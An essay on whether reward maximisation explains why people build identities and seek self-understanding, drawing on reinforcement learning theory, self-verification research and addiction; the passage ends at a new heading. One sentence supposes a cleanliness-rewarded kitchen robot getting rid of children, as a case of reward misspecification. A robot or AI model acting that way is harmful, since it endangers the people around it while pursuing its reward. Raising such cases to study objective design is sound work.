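# Can reward maximisation explain why people build an identity and seek to understand themselves?

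## What it means to say that people maximise reward

Reward maximisation is the idea that a single quantity, called reward, explains what an organism does. The organism repeats behaviour that has brought it more reward and drops behaviour that has brought it less. Psychologists who trained animals with food and punishment used an early form of the idea about a century ago. Its modern form comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner improves its behaviour by trial and error. Neuroscientists, psychologists and economists now use the same mathematics to model human choice.

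The idea of reward maximisation fits a thirsty monkey pressing a lever for juice. It fits less obviously when people turn down money because taking it would make them feel like cheats, practise for years to become musicians, or ask a friend for an honest opinion they know will hurt. Whether these people are maximising reward depends a good deal on what "reward" and "maximise" mean, and writers on the subject use both words in several senses.

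### Reward, expectation and error

A reward signal is a single number that a learner receives at each moment and uses to become more or less likely to repeat what it just did. A reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each situation or action yields. For example, a video game designer might write a reward function that gives ten points for each pellet eaten. The points the player receives during play are the reward signal.

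A learner of this kind tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards, not just the next one. Because the future is uncertain, it averages this sum over the ways things might turn out, usually giving later rewards less weight. An action can therefore have value without being rewarding in itself. In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has value because it leads to drinking.

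Nobody knows these sums in advance, so the learner estimates them and corrects the estimates as it goes. The correction depends on the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Suppose a customer expects the coffee in a new café to be worth 4 and finds it worth 10. The error is 6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises by 0.6, to 4.6. A second cup of the same value produces an error of 5.4 and raises the estimate to 5.14. The corrections shrink as the estimate approaches the true value, and the customer learns nothing from a reward they fully expect. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a fuller version called Q-learning, in which the learner adds the discounted value of the best next action to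 the reward it has just received. Credit for a distant reward therefore passes back, step by step, to the actions that lead to it.

In the mid-1990s, researchers found that a rule of this kind closely approximates the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals. These neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. Much of the confidence that reward learning describes people as well as machines comes from that finding.

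### Where the number comes from

Unlike a player in a game, a person has no designer handing out points. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call the resulting difficulty the reward paradox. The world supplies sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the organism has to work out for itself what each one is worth. Evolution can settle some of these values, since the brain has dedicated circuits for hunger and fatigue. But a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian, whose moral attitude is hard to treat as another feature of the outside world.

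One account of reward revives an old theory of bodily drives. The body has setpoints, or desired levels, for things like food and water, and reward is the reduction in distance between its present state and those setpoints. For someone who is one unit short of food and three units short of water, the straight-line distance is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces it to about 2.24, a reward of 0.93. A unit of food reduces it only to 3, a reward of 0.16. The same meal can therefore bring different rewards on different days, depending on what the body lacks, without an outside scorer.

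Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for more abstract things, such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. This could help explain identity through reward, but it changes the kind of reward involved. If moral worth has a setpoint, then the reward for returning a lost wallet depends on what the finder believes about her own character. This is not a simple reward signal, meaning one that the brain could compute from things like food, pain or a smile without using the person's beliefs about who they are. The proposal also leaves open how people come to have a setpoint for moral worth and how the brain would measure the distance from it.

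### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the general claim its standard form in 2004. According to his reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

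In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further, proposing in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Their example was a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where the utensils go, and encourage young children to make less mess.

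Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot might equally get rid of the children. Someone has to tell it beforehand what it must not do, and that knowledge does not come from the reward. His more interesting objection is that people innovate even though the typical innovator can expect to gain very little, and may lose slightly, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. A defender of reward can count a sense of calling or personal fulfilment as part of the innovator's reward. Glukhov answers that the reward function then has to contain the whole complexity of the innovator's surroundings, so nobody can say what the innovator is maximising or how the innovator would know. Innovators could not learn the function from experience either, because few people start enough companies to estimate the average return.

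Glukhov also cites crime, arguing that most criminals would earn more over a lifetime from honest work. This shows only that criminals do not maximise income, and few defenders of the reward hypothesis would claim that they do. The argument about innovators is harder to answer, because it depends on how broadly one can define a reward function before it stops explaining anything.

### Three claims in one phrase

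Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. The as-if claim is that an observer can describe a person's choices as though they maximised some quantity. This implies nothing about the mental process behind those choices. The shaping claim is that past rewards formed the person's present habits and desires. The aiming claim is that the person wants reward itself, and would get it another way if one were available.

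A man refuses to sell his grandfather's watch. An observer can easily write down a function that scores keeping the watch above taking the money. Warmth and praise in childhood may also have attached him to his family and its belongings. Neither point implies that he keeps the watch for the pleasant feeling it gives him, or that he would give it up for a pill that produced the same feeling.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, bears on the aiming claim. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain to make you think and feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached (lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame reproduce the passage). In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, you could programme the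 rest of your life this way. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that more matters to them than how their lives feel from the inside. If he was right, people do not aim only at pleasant experience. This does not count against the shaping claim, because years of rewarding friendship might leave someone caring about her friends rather than the feeling of having them.

Philosophers long thought it obvious that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, whether they would want to leave if their lives so far had taken place inside the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to leave, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and half of those told they would wake up as rich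 artists in Monaco. If contact with reality were what people valued, many more should have chosen to leave. On this view, the more likely explanation is status quo bias, a preference for whatever life one already has. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion. People may also reasonably care about the particular friends and home they would lose by leaving.

Dan Weijers tried to write a fairer version of Nozick's thought experiment in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked participants what a stranger called Boris should do, in a story designed so that neither life had the advantage of familiarity. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 per cent of 82 people chose the machine for Boris, while 16 per cent of 79 people would enter Nozick's original. About 16 points of that gap came from removing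 distracting details, and about 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later replaced the machine with a pill and found that people were more willing to accept it.

So the refusal is much less solid than Nozick supposed, but this is not enough to defend the aiming claim. Nearly half of Weijers's participants kept Boris in the real world even in the version most favourable to the machine, and a person who keeps a familiar life when a more pleasant one is available is not maximising pleasant experience either. People's answers to a hypothetical story are also rather weak evidence of what they would do if offered a real machine.

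### How reward can shape a desire for something else

AI researcher Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes how the shaping claim could be true while the aiming claim is false. The essay is mainly about artificial learners, but its leading example is a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led up to it. Those thoughts were mostly about the world, such as that seeing friends would be fun, that the pizza shop was close, and that the slice was within reach. Similar thoughts come more readily next time, so the person becomes keener on friends and pizza, but keener on reward only to the extent that they were thinking about reward when it arrived.

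Turner uses this to explain why people do not generally seek to wirehead (stimulate their own reward circuits directly). By the time someone can understand the option, they already care about other things, such as their dog. They foresee that wireheading would turn them into someone who no longer looked after the dog, so they decline. He draws a comparison with evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that want it above all else.

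Mathematicians have proved that many reinforcement learners, given enough time, settle on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner argues that this doesn't apply to people, because the proofs assume a learner that tries everything sufficiently often, and no sensible person does. Cocaine may be extremely rewarding, but that reward can't reinforce cocaine use in someone who never takes it.

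Other writers dispute how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the essayist Gwern's view that a broad range of learning algorithms do target reward. Turner himself accepts that an idealised planner would target reward if it searched through possible futures for the most rewarding one, and people certainly plan. *Two notions of a goal* adds the complication that people keep learning while they act, so the process that forms their desires runs at the same time as the process that works to satisfy them.

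Turner thinks, however, that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Pleasure and the brain's reward signal may not be the same thing, but the example suggests that people sometimes aim at pleasant experience. Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments as it applies to language models, which have already read about reward before anyone trains them with it. He thinks the argument still applies to people, who come to value friends and interests long before they hear of a reward system. His account therefore shows that people can want things other than the reward that formed their desires, though experiments are still needed to find out how often they do.

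### What a reward function can express

The as-if claim looks the safest of the three because it rules out almost nothing. A reward function that assigns 1 to whatever a person in fact did and 0 to everything else makes the monk and the gambler both perfect maximisers. Such a function fits every possible life equally well, so it doesn't help predict what either man will do tomorrow.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) presents a more rigorous version of the same trick. If a person's preferences over whole histories are orderly enough, a single number, the utility, can represent how good each history is. We can then define the reward for a new event as the utility of the history with the event minus the utility of the history without it. These rewards add up to the original utility. But calculating them may need a complete memory of everything that has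 happened, which no creature with a limited brain has.

Researchers therefore usually require a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and the present action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks no such reward can capture. One is to cross a grid while always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the situation is described only by the traveller's position, no Markov reward can make the four acceptable ways of moving more rewarding than all the others.

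Another of their examples, adapted to family life, concerns a couple who want to spend one holiday with each set of parents and do not mind which. Suppose Christmas gives a reward of *p* with his parents and *q* with hers, and Easter gives *r* with his and *s* with hers. The two fair plans have total rewards of *p + s* and *q + r*, and the two unfair plans have *p + r* and *q + s*. Each pair adds up to *p + q + r + s*, so the fair plans cannot both have higher totals than the unfair ones, whatever numbers the couple choose.

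In nearly every condition they tested, Abel and colleagues found sets of acceptable behaviours with no matching reward function. They drew 200 random sets for each condition, using small artificial environments that typically had four situations and three actions. The share of sets without a matching reward function grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

A couple's fairness to their two families is a pattern across visits, so a single visit cannot show it. Consistency and loyalty are also patterns of conduct, and they are among the things people most often want to be true of themselves. A reward function can favour the fair plans if the situation at Easter is defined to include where the couple spent Christmas. The proof therefore does not rule out a reward-based account of identity, but it suggests that the reward function would have to depend on some record of how the person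 has behaved. A person's beliefs about themselves could be one such record.

Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. There are five conditions, and all five are necessary:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting chocolate instead.
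- Continuity: given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: placing the same experience before two different futures may shrink the gap between them, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that depends only on that experience, but may not reverse their order.

When these conditions hold, the utility of an experience *t* followed by a history *h* is *r(t) + γ(t)u(h)*, which is the reward for the experience plus the discounted utility of what follows. The couple break the last condition because Easter with her parents is the better choice if they spent Christmas with his, but the worse choice if they spent it with hers.

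Other familiar attitudes violate other conditions. Bowling and colleagues show that pursuing one payoff while keeping another above a fixed floor can violate both independence and continuity. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible without ever falling below a certain standard of honesty may well have a goal of this form. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) challenge the completeness condition. Philosophers have argued that some values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be ranked against each other, which is different from being indifferent between them. A scalar reward (a single number) cannot represent that difference. Abel and colleagues do not reject the reward hypothesis for this reason, but they want researchers to notice what it excludes.

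Reward could instead consist of several numbers. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proved that for any set of fixed rules of behaviour, including the couple's, some reward with several dimensions characterises it. Bowling and colleagues observe that using several numbers means giving up at least one of the five conditions. They also defend a single number against the objection that humans are irrational, arguing that people may have orderly goals and still pursue them badly. This argument is logically fair, but if people pursue their goals badly, it is harder to tell from their behaviour whether those goals are orderly.

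Another difficulty is that a reward function can assign numbers to situations only after something has divided life into situations. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the dietary laws, yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?". Aronowitz argues that part of what Masha values survives in how she divides up her options. If so, a person's identity can affect their choices without appearing in their reward function.

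### Whether human learning uses reward values

The shaping claim is about mechanism, so experiments can test it, and recent results fit the standard account less well. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), the cognitive scientist Anne Collins re-analysed seven data sets from hundreds of people who had learned by trial and error which action to take. In the usual model, people keep a running estimate of each action's value and adjust it by the prediction error. Collins found that two other processes together explained the choices better. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) describes them as a fast working memory of limited capacity, which takes account of whether an outcome was good or bad, and a slower habit process, which is insensitive to outcomes.

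A habit process that ignores success can still help a person learn, because working memory soon guides the person towards actions that have been rewarded. The habit process then strengthens whatever the person does most, and by that stage most of it is correct. From outside, the combination looks much like learning from reward values, although the person has stored no such values.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion by a different method, also in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They built artificial neural networks into conventional models of learning, so that each component could take almost any form, and fitted these models to a large set of human choices. The successful models needed flexible memories that kept a rich record of the past, not just a single running prediction of reward.

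The evidence on dopamine is now mixed too. Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don't Feel Rewarding?* covers a 2025 study in *Nature*, in which Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine signals in mice that track an action prediction error, the gap between the action an animal takes and the action it was disposed to take. This error carries no information about value, and the researchers think animals use it to learn habits.

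People may still learn reward values. Collins's evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, which suit working memory, and the older findings on dopamine and reward still stand. Outcomes also matter in her account, since working memory registers them. But given the new work, we can no longer assume that a person's lasting dispositions must come from past rewards. If habits form by repetition alone, a person could become an early riser largely by getting up early, whether or not doing so was rewarding.

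### Identity-building, self-understanding and three tests

A person's self-concept is what they believe about their own traits, values and ties to others. Identity-building means acting to confirm, strengthen or change the kind of person one is. The man who refuses to sell the watch is doing this, and so is a smoker who turns down a cigarette because she now thinks of herself as a non-smoker. Identity-building also includes setting oneself hard goals for no outside prize and trying to change one's own values. Self-understanding means knowing what one is like and being able to make sense of one's actions. Someone who rereads old diaries to work out why their marriage failed is seeking self-understanding, even if the answer is unlikely to make them feel better.

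For each kind of behaviour that seems to go beyond reward, a defender of reward maximisation can attempt a reconstruction, which is an argument that the behaviour follows from some reward function after all. Finding a function that fits is trivial, because one can always be defined that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever happened. A reconstruction therefore has to pass three tests before it explains anything.

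Whether reward explains why people build an identity depends partly on what the reward function has to mention. If it needs to mention only food, comfort and other people's smiles, then reward does explain something about identity. If it has to mention "being an honest person", then the person's idea of honesty and of themselves provides most of the explanation, and the reward function only assigns a number to being that kind of person.

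The second test is whether a brain could compute the function. The function can use only information that the person has when they choose, and it has to work within the limits of human memory. Even if it fits the person's behaviour well, a function fails this test if it requires a perfect record of their whole life, or if they could learn it only by living through the same career fifty times.

The third is whether the account predicts anything that a rival does not. Suppose a woman volunteers at a hospice, either for the warm feeling it gives her or because she sees herself as someone who helps. Both explanations fit the fact that she turns up every week. But if she does it for the feeling, she should volunteer less when she has an easier way to get that feeling, whereas the second explanation predicts little change.

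## People with a poor opinion of themselves who prefer their critics

Approval seems to be one of the simplest rewards. Studies cited in *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) found that infants prefer voices with an approving melody by four and a half months and smiling faces by five months. A baby needs no opinion of itself to have these preferences. If adults wanted approval in the same way, a woman who thinks she is dull would enjoy being called fascinating at least as much as anyone else would.

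The psychologist William Swann has argued since the early 1980s that people with a poor opinion of themselves often prefer their critics. His theory of self-verification holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when the picture is unflattering. The competing theory of self-enhancement holds that people want feedback that improves their view of themselves, whatever that view is now. A confident person who seeks praise fits both theories, because praise both flatters her and confirms her view of herself. The theories disagree mainly about people with negative self-views, so most of the useful evidence comes from them.

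### Choosing between two evaluators

In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) asked people to choose between meeting an evaluator who had formed a favourable impression of them and one who had formed an unfavourable impression. Swann (1997), in *The Trouble with Change*, reports that people with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one.

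The participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they chose. One person with low self-esteem said that the favourable evaluation sounded good but might not be correct, and picked the critic, who "seems to know more about me". Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler used the recordings to compare two possible motives for choosing an evaluator, to feel good and to make the world seem predictable. People with positive self-views showed both motives, but the wish for predictability best explained why people with negative self-views chose a critic.

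The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) later expressed the results of many such studies as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect one. For the first of the two 1992 studies, which had 81 participants, the correlations were .13 for self-verification and .14 for self-enhancement. If the two groups had clearly opposite preferences, the self-verification figure would normally be much larger.

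Other experiments make up for this. Swann counts more than a dozen replications, covering men and women and traits as different as intelligence and dominance. In one, people chose to meet an evaluator who shared their view of themselves rather than leave for a different experiment, so they were not just picking the less uncomfortable of two meetings. Swann is an author of 10 of the 19 studies of feedback seeking in Kwang and Swann's final analysis. But eight of the nine studies by other researchers also found a self-verification effect, with correlations from .18 to .50, while the ninth found no effect.

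Swann also says that clinically depressed people seek negative evaluations more than people with low self-esteem do, presumably because they are surer of their faults. This claim is less well supported. Kwang and Swann merged the two groups, noting that the difference between them in the study behind the claim was not statistically significant.

### Why praise appeals first

Many of the people who chose the critic had liked the praise at first. Swann's explanation is that liking praise takes less thought than preferring the critic. A person only has to recognise a compliment to like it, but to find it wrong she has to recall her view of herself and compare the compliment with it.

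If so, anything that interrupts the comparison should restore the preference for praise. Swann and his colleagues tested this in 1990 by rushing some participants and making others rehearse a phone number while they chose. People with negative self-views tended to pick the favourable evaluator, but reversed their choice once they could think freely again. Conversely, Hixon and Swann (1993) found in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* that people with a chance to reflect on themselves were more likely to choose a partner who confirmed their self-view.

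Ashokkumar and Swann describe a similar pattern in how people respond to a romantic partner's compliments. In experiments, people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else did when they thought of it as a remark about one thing they had done. They enjoyed it less when they thought about what it meant, which encouraged them to compare it with their general opinion of themselves. The praise was equally kind in both cases, so a reward that depends only on kindness can't explain the difference.

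### Husbands and wives

Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde (1992), in *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"*, found the same crossover in marriage, where more is at stake than in choosing a stranger to talk to in a laboratory. People with positive self-concepts were more committed to spouses who thought well of them, while people with negative self-concepts were more committed to spouses who thought poorly of them.

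A second study, published in 1994, compared married couples with dating couples. Among 165 married people, intimacy was higher when the spouse's view of them more closely matched their own (a correlation of .30), and was unrelated to how favourable the spouse's view was. Among 179 people who were dating, intimacy rose with how favourable the partner's view was (a correlation of .19), and the match made no difference. Even people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely highly. That last result is hard to explain by self-enhancement, which implies that people should welcome even extreme admiration.

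These are correlations, however, so other causes are possible. Years with a contemptuous husband could give a woman a low opinion of herself and also convince her that she could not manage without him. She would then report both a negative self-view and strong commitment without preferring contempt. The experiments with evaluators avoid this problem because the evaluators were strangers who had not shaped the participants' self-views.

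### Undoing a success

People may also resist good news about themselves by spoiling it. In the classic demonstration, *Performance expectancy as a determinant of actual performance* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1962), students took a supposed test of social sensitivity, in which they tried to pick out the person with schizophrenia from photographs of faces. Invented scores led some students to expect to do badly. Some of them then received a high score on the last round, and the experimenter used a pretext to make them repeat it. They changed more of their answers than students who had expected to do badly and did, and so gave up some of their success.

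Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed results, and psychologists have disagreed about what it means. The students may have performed consistently because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. If so, simple reward easily explains the result, because the students were giving up a good score for an authority's approval. In a thesis on this problem, Kay Alice Schlappe judged the earlier studies inconclusive because whenever researchers changed the pressure to be consistent, they also changed the pressure to achieve. Her partial replication, with 46 psychology students, separated the two by telling one group that the test needed reliable answers and leading another to think that it revealed their personality.

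There is still little research on how people act when they receive unwelcome feedback. Kwang and Swann dropped four studies of persistence from their analysis because someone who keeps working after praise may be enjoying the praise or trying to disprove it. That left one study, of 24 people, which measured how much they argued with an evaluator who had misjudged them. The evidence for self-verification therefore comes much more from whom people choose and believe than from self-sabotage.

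### When each motive wins

Kwang and Swann compared the two motives across all the studies that had measured both. They defined self-enhancement as the overall preference for favourable feedback, and self-verification as the extent to which people with positive self-views preferred such feedback more than people with negative self-views did. By this definition, a self-verification effect can appear even if nobody prefers criticism, as long as people who think badly of themselves like praise less than others do.

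| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback, such as how accurate it is | 38 | .30 | .18 |
| Feelings after feedback | 25 | .13 | .29 |
| Which feedback or evaluator people seek | 19 | .25 | .22 |
| Quality of relationships with a low risk of rejection | 5 | .19 | .05 |
| Quality of relationships with a high risk of rejection | 10 | .08 | .31 |

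The difference between .25 and .22 deserves little weight. Kwang and Swann tested it as though each participant were a separate observation, but the variation they report is between studies. Counting the 19 studies instead gives a standard error of .25/√19, or about .06, which is twice the difference. The same calculation also makes the lead of self-verification in people's thoughts uncertain. The results for feelings and for both kinds of relationship still hold.

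In studies of feedback seeking, the evidence favoured self-verification when people had to choose which feedback to receive, and self-enhancement when they only rated how much they would like each kind. People can apparently find praise more attractive and still choose other feedback.

The risk of rejection makes a large difference to whether people with negative self-views prefer their critics. Kwang and Swann counted the risk as high for dating couples, and for married people whose spouses judged their overall worth or qualities such as warmth. They counted it as low for married people whose spouses judged something specific, such as intelligence. An experiment by Rudich and Vallacher had suggested this division to them. When 50 participants thought that the critic was also likely to reject them, those with negative self-views preferred the favourable evaluator even more strongly than confident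 people did. Kwang and Swann suggest that people will not seek the truth about themselves from someone who may be about to leave them.

Roughly 70 per cent of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. In older studies where researchers found that participants liked praise but never asked what they thought of themselves, most of the apparent self-enhancement could therefore be self-verification by people who already thought well of themselves.

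### A reward function with two terms

A defender of reward maximisation has an obvious answer to all this, which is that people find two things rewarding. They like favourable feedback and they like feedback that fits. Let *f* be how favourable an evaluation is and *s* how favourably the person sees herself, both on a scale from −10 to 10. Then

reward = *a* × *f* − *b* × |*f* − *s*|

where *a* is the weight on praise, *b* is the weight on fit, and |*f* − *s*| is the distance between the evaluation and the self-view.

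A man who rates himself at −6 can meet an admirer who rates him at 8 or a critic who rates him at −6. Meeting the admirer is worth 8*a* − 14*b*. Meeting the critic is worth −6*a*, with no *b* term because the critic agrees with him exactly. He chooses the critic whenever *b* is greater than *a*. A man who rates himself at 8 chooses the admirer whatever the weights are, because her rating is higher than the critic's and matches his own.

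The function accounts for several of the results. Hurrying someone or occupying his memory stops him working out the distance, which has the same effect as setting *b* to zero, so everybody chooses the admirer. The function also predicts that someone who rates herself at 5 will prefer a husband who also rates her at 5 to one who rates her at 10, again provided that *b* is greater than *a*. After the liking for praise and the comparison with the self-view, Swann describes a possible third stage in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of their options, which is close to what a reward theorist would expect.

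A man who prefers his critic in the laboratory may prefer an admirer on a date. To explain dating couples, then, the reward function needs another term that subtracts something for the chance of being left. This is a reasonable addition, since rejection does harm. But with three adjustable weights, the function could fit almost any pattern of results unless somebody measures the weights separately.

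### What the fitted models estimate

In *Learning about the self*, Elder, Davis and Hughes (2022) modelled how people learn about themselves by combining reinforcement learning with a network of linked traits that represents the self-concept. Students evaluated themselves on various traits and received feedback from others. They learned more from favourable feedback than from unfavourable feedback, and they changed their minds less about traits that had many implications for other traits. Elder and colleagues concluded that desires for positivity and for coherence both limit what people learn. Their 2023 follow-up, *A fluid self-concept*, studied how the brain keeps the self-concept positive and coherent while it takes in feedback.

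This is good evidence that both influences exist, but it doesn't give values for *a* and *b*. The models describe how people change their beliefs after feedback, whereas the two-term function describes which feedback they would choose. Someone might learn little from criticism and still seek it out.

In *Self-utility distance as a computational approach to understanding self-concept clarity*, García-Arch, Korn and Fuentemilla (2025) asked 155 students to rate, from 1 to 100, how well each of 50 adjectives described them and how useful each trait was in their present lives. The self-utility distance is the average gap between the two ratings. A very independent person in a firm that does everything in teams would have a large gap for "independent". Students with larger average gaps had a less clear sense of who they were (a correlation of −.57), and the relationship remained after allowing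 for self-esteem. Among 323 people recruited online, the correlation was −.40.

García-Arch and colleagues compare this distance to an uncorrected prediction error. An artificial learner changes behaviour that isn't rewarded, but people's traits change much more slowly. The independent employee may therefore stay independent even though she knows it doesn't help her at work.

Their third study asked what people do with such a signal. After rating themselves, 85 students estimated how useful each trait was and then saw the average estimate of 232 similar people. In the basic learning model, an error about one trait spreads to related traits. If a student underestimates the usefulness of being responsible by 30 points, and "responsible" has a correlation of .5 with "punctual", then half the error counts towards her next estimate for "punctual", scaled by her learning rate. García-Arch and colleagues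 compared five models. One of them involved no learning, and two had separate learning rates for feedback that widened the gap and feedback that narrowed it. The best model mixed ordinary learning with the student's view of herself:

estimated usefulness = *γ* × self-rating + (1 − *γ*) × estimate learned from others

The average value of *γ* was .253, so the self-rating supplied about a quarter of the estimate. Suppose a student rates herself 80 for independence and has learned from others that its usefulness is about 40. The model predicts that she will estimate its usefulness at about 50. This model was the best fit for about 90 per cent of the students, and those with a higher *γ* tended to have a clearer self-concept.

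*γ* may reflect more than a desire for coherence. A student who has been independent all her life has her own evidence of how well independence has served her, and she would be sensible to give it some weight against the opinion of strangers. Half the adjectives were positive and half negative, and most people probably think that positive traits are both useful and true of them. Some of the apparent pull of the self-concept may come from that overlap. The feedback concerned the traits in general, not the students, so the model has no term for praise and cannot show how much praise people would give up for feedback that better fits their self-concept.

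### Whether fit is a kind of reward

Swann's own explanation of why people want feedback that fits their self-views is quite compatible with reward maximisation. People use their self-views to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to behave, and evaluations that contradict those views make the world harder to predict. On this account, feedback that fits could have become valuable because it leads to other rewards, as grinding coffee beans does. For example, a child who knows her place in the playground gets into fewer fights. Children do start to prefer evaluations that confirm their self-views by middle childhood.

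The participants in Swann's experiments cared about fit even when choosing a stranger with whom they had no future. This suggests that people have come to want fit for itself, rather than only for what it leads to, even if past rewards taught them to. The evidence isn't decisive, because a preference learned over many years might well persist through an hour in a laboratory.

Feedback that fits people's view of themselves might also be rewarding because it relieves anxiety. Ashokkumar and Swann report that people with low self-esteem become anxious after a success. In one study, people with negative self-views showed bodily signs of threat, such as changes in blood pressure, when they were praised. When criticised, they showed signs of readiness to engage. But people generally report feeling better after favourable feedback, and whether the feedback fits their self-view has a much weaker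 effect on their feelings. If reward means pleasant feeling, then someone who enjoys praise more but chooses the critic is not maximising it. Kwang and Swann reply that feelings are no better a guide to what people want than their choices are. That may be right, but it means that reward is not the same as pleasure.

A simpler explanation, which needs no desire for fit, is that the man who rates himself at −6 may just want an accurate opinion. He believes he is a −6, so anyone who agrees with him seems like a good judge, and anyone who admires him seems like a poor one. In that case he wants information, which a later section considers as a reward in its own right. One could separate the two desires by giving him an admirer whose judgement he has independent reasons to trust, such as a teacher who has been right about everyone else. He should go to her if he wants accuracy, but still avoid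 her if he wants fit.

A therapy study described by Swann suggests that being understood matters as well. Therapists first built warm relationships with their patients, then told them things, some of them harsh, that confirmed their self-views. Two weeks later, these patients had higher self-esteem than patients who had received no feedback. This is a curious result for either theory, since patients thought better of themselves after having their faults confirmed. However, because the comparison group received no feedback, any careful attention might have had the same effect as accurate criticism.

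A brain could plausibly compute the two-term function, because it needs only the person's present self-view and the evaluation she is considering, not a complete record of her life. The experiments with phone numbers also show that the comparison takes effort, as a real calculation should.

The function has to include *s*, the person's opinion of herself, which is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped to explain identity by simple reward. The first term could be a smile, but the second contains *s* in every version considered above. If the reward is relief from anxiety, the anxiety comes from a clash with *s*. The same criticism is worth more to one person than to another because of what each believes about herself, and the function takes that belief as given.

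So far, the function makes mostly the same predictions as Swann's self-verification theory. If *a* and *b* are stable features of a person, an experimenter could estimate them from her choices between evaluators and use them to predict how much praise she would give up for an accurate reference, or how she would respond to a husband who praises her too much. Self-verification theory alone does not quantify this trade-off. If the weights varied from one situation to the next, calling fit a reward would add very little.

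### Addiction and who one takes oneself to be

In *Addiction and the Self* (2021), the philosopher Hanna Pickard applies a related idea to addiction. She argues that people with addictions take drugs because the drugs have value for them, and not only because a disease compels them. For some, part of that value is that using drugs sustains their sense of who they are. Someone who has thought of himself as an addict for twenty years may have no other identity, so recovery threatens to leave him without one. Addicts are also expected to keep using drugs however much it harms them, so he confirms that he is an addict by continuing.

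One possible explanation for this is simple reward. The drug is pleasant, or at least ends the misery of withdrawal, and other users provide company. A man who gives up being an addict usually also gives up his friends and daily routine. On this view, he clings to the identity to keep these things, and "addict" is only a label for the life that contains them.

A second reply includes identity in the calculation of reward. García-Arch and colleagues suggest that people may hold on to harmful symptoms that feel like part of themselves because those symptoms have high utility. This is speculation, since they studied no patients, and unless somebody measures the utility separately, the only evidence for it is that the symptoms persist. A more useful version comes from their learning model. If people's self-concept influences their estimates of what is useful, a man who sees himself as an addict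 will overestimate what drugs do for him and discount other people's evidence that the drugs are ruining his life. His identity as an addict need not be rewarding in itself if it distorts his judgement of what is rewarding.

Pickard's account and the reply from simple reward lead to different predictions about treatment. Suppose two programmes offer the same medication, the same income and equally good company, but only one also gives its members a role they can come to see as their own, such as training as a carpenter. If only drugs, comfort and friends matter, the two programmes should have similar relapse rates, whereas if Pickard is right, the programme that offers the role should have a lower rate.

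## Behaving well when nobody else can see

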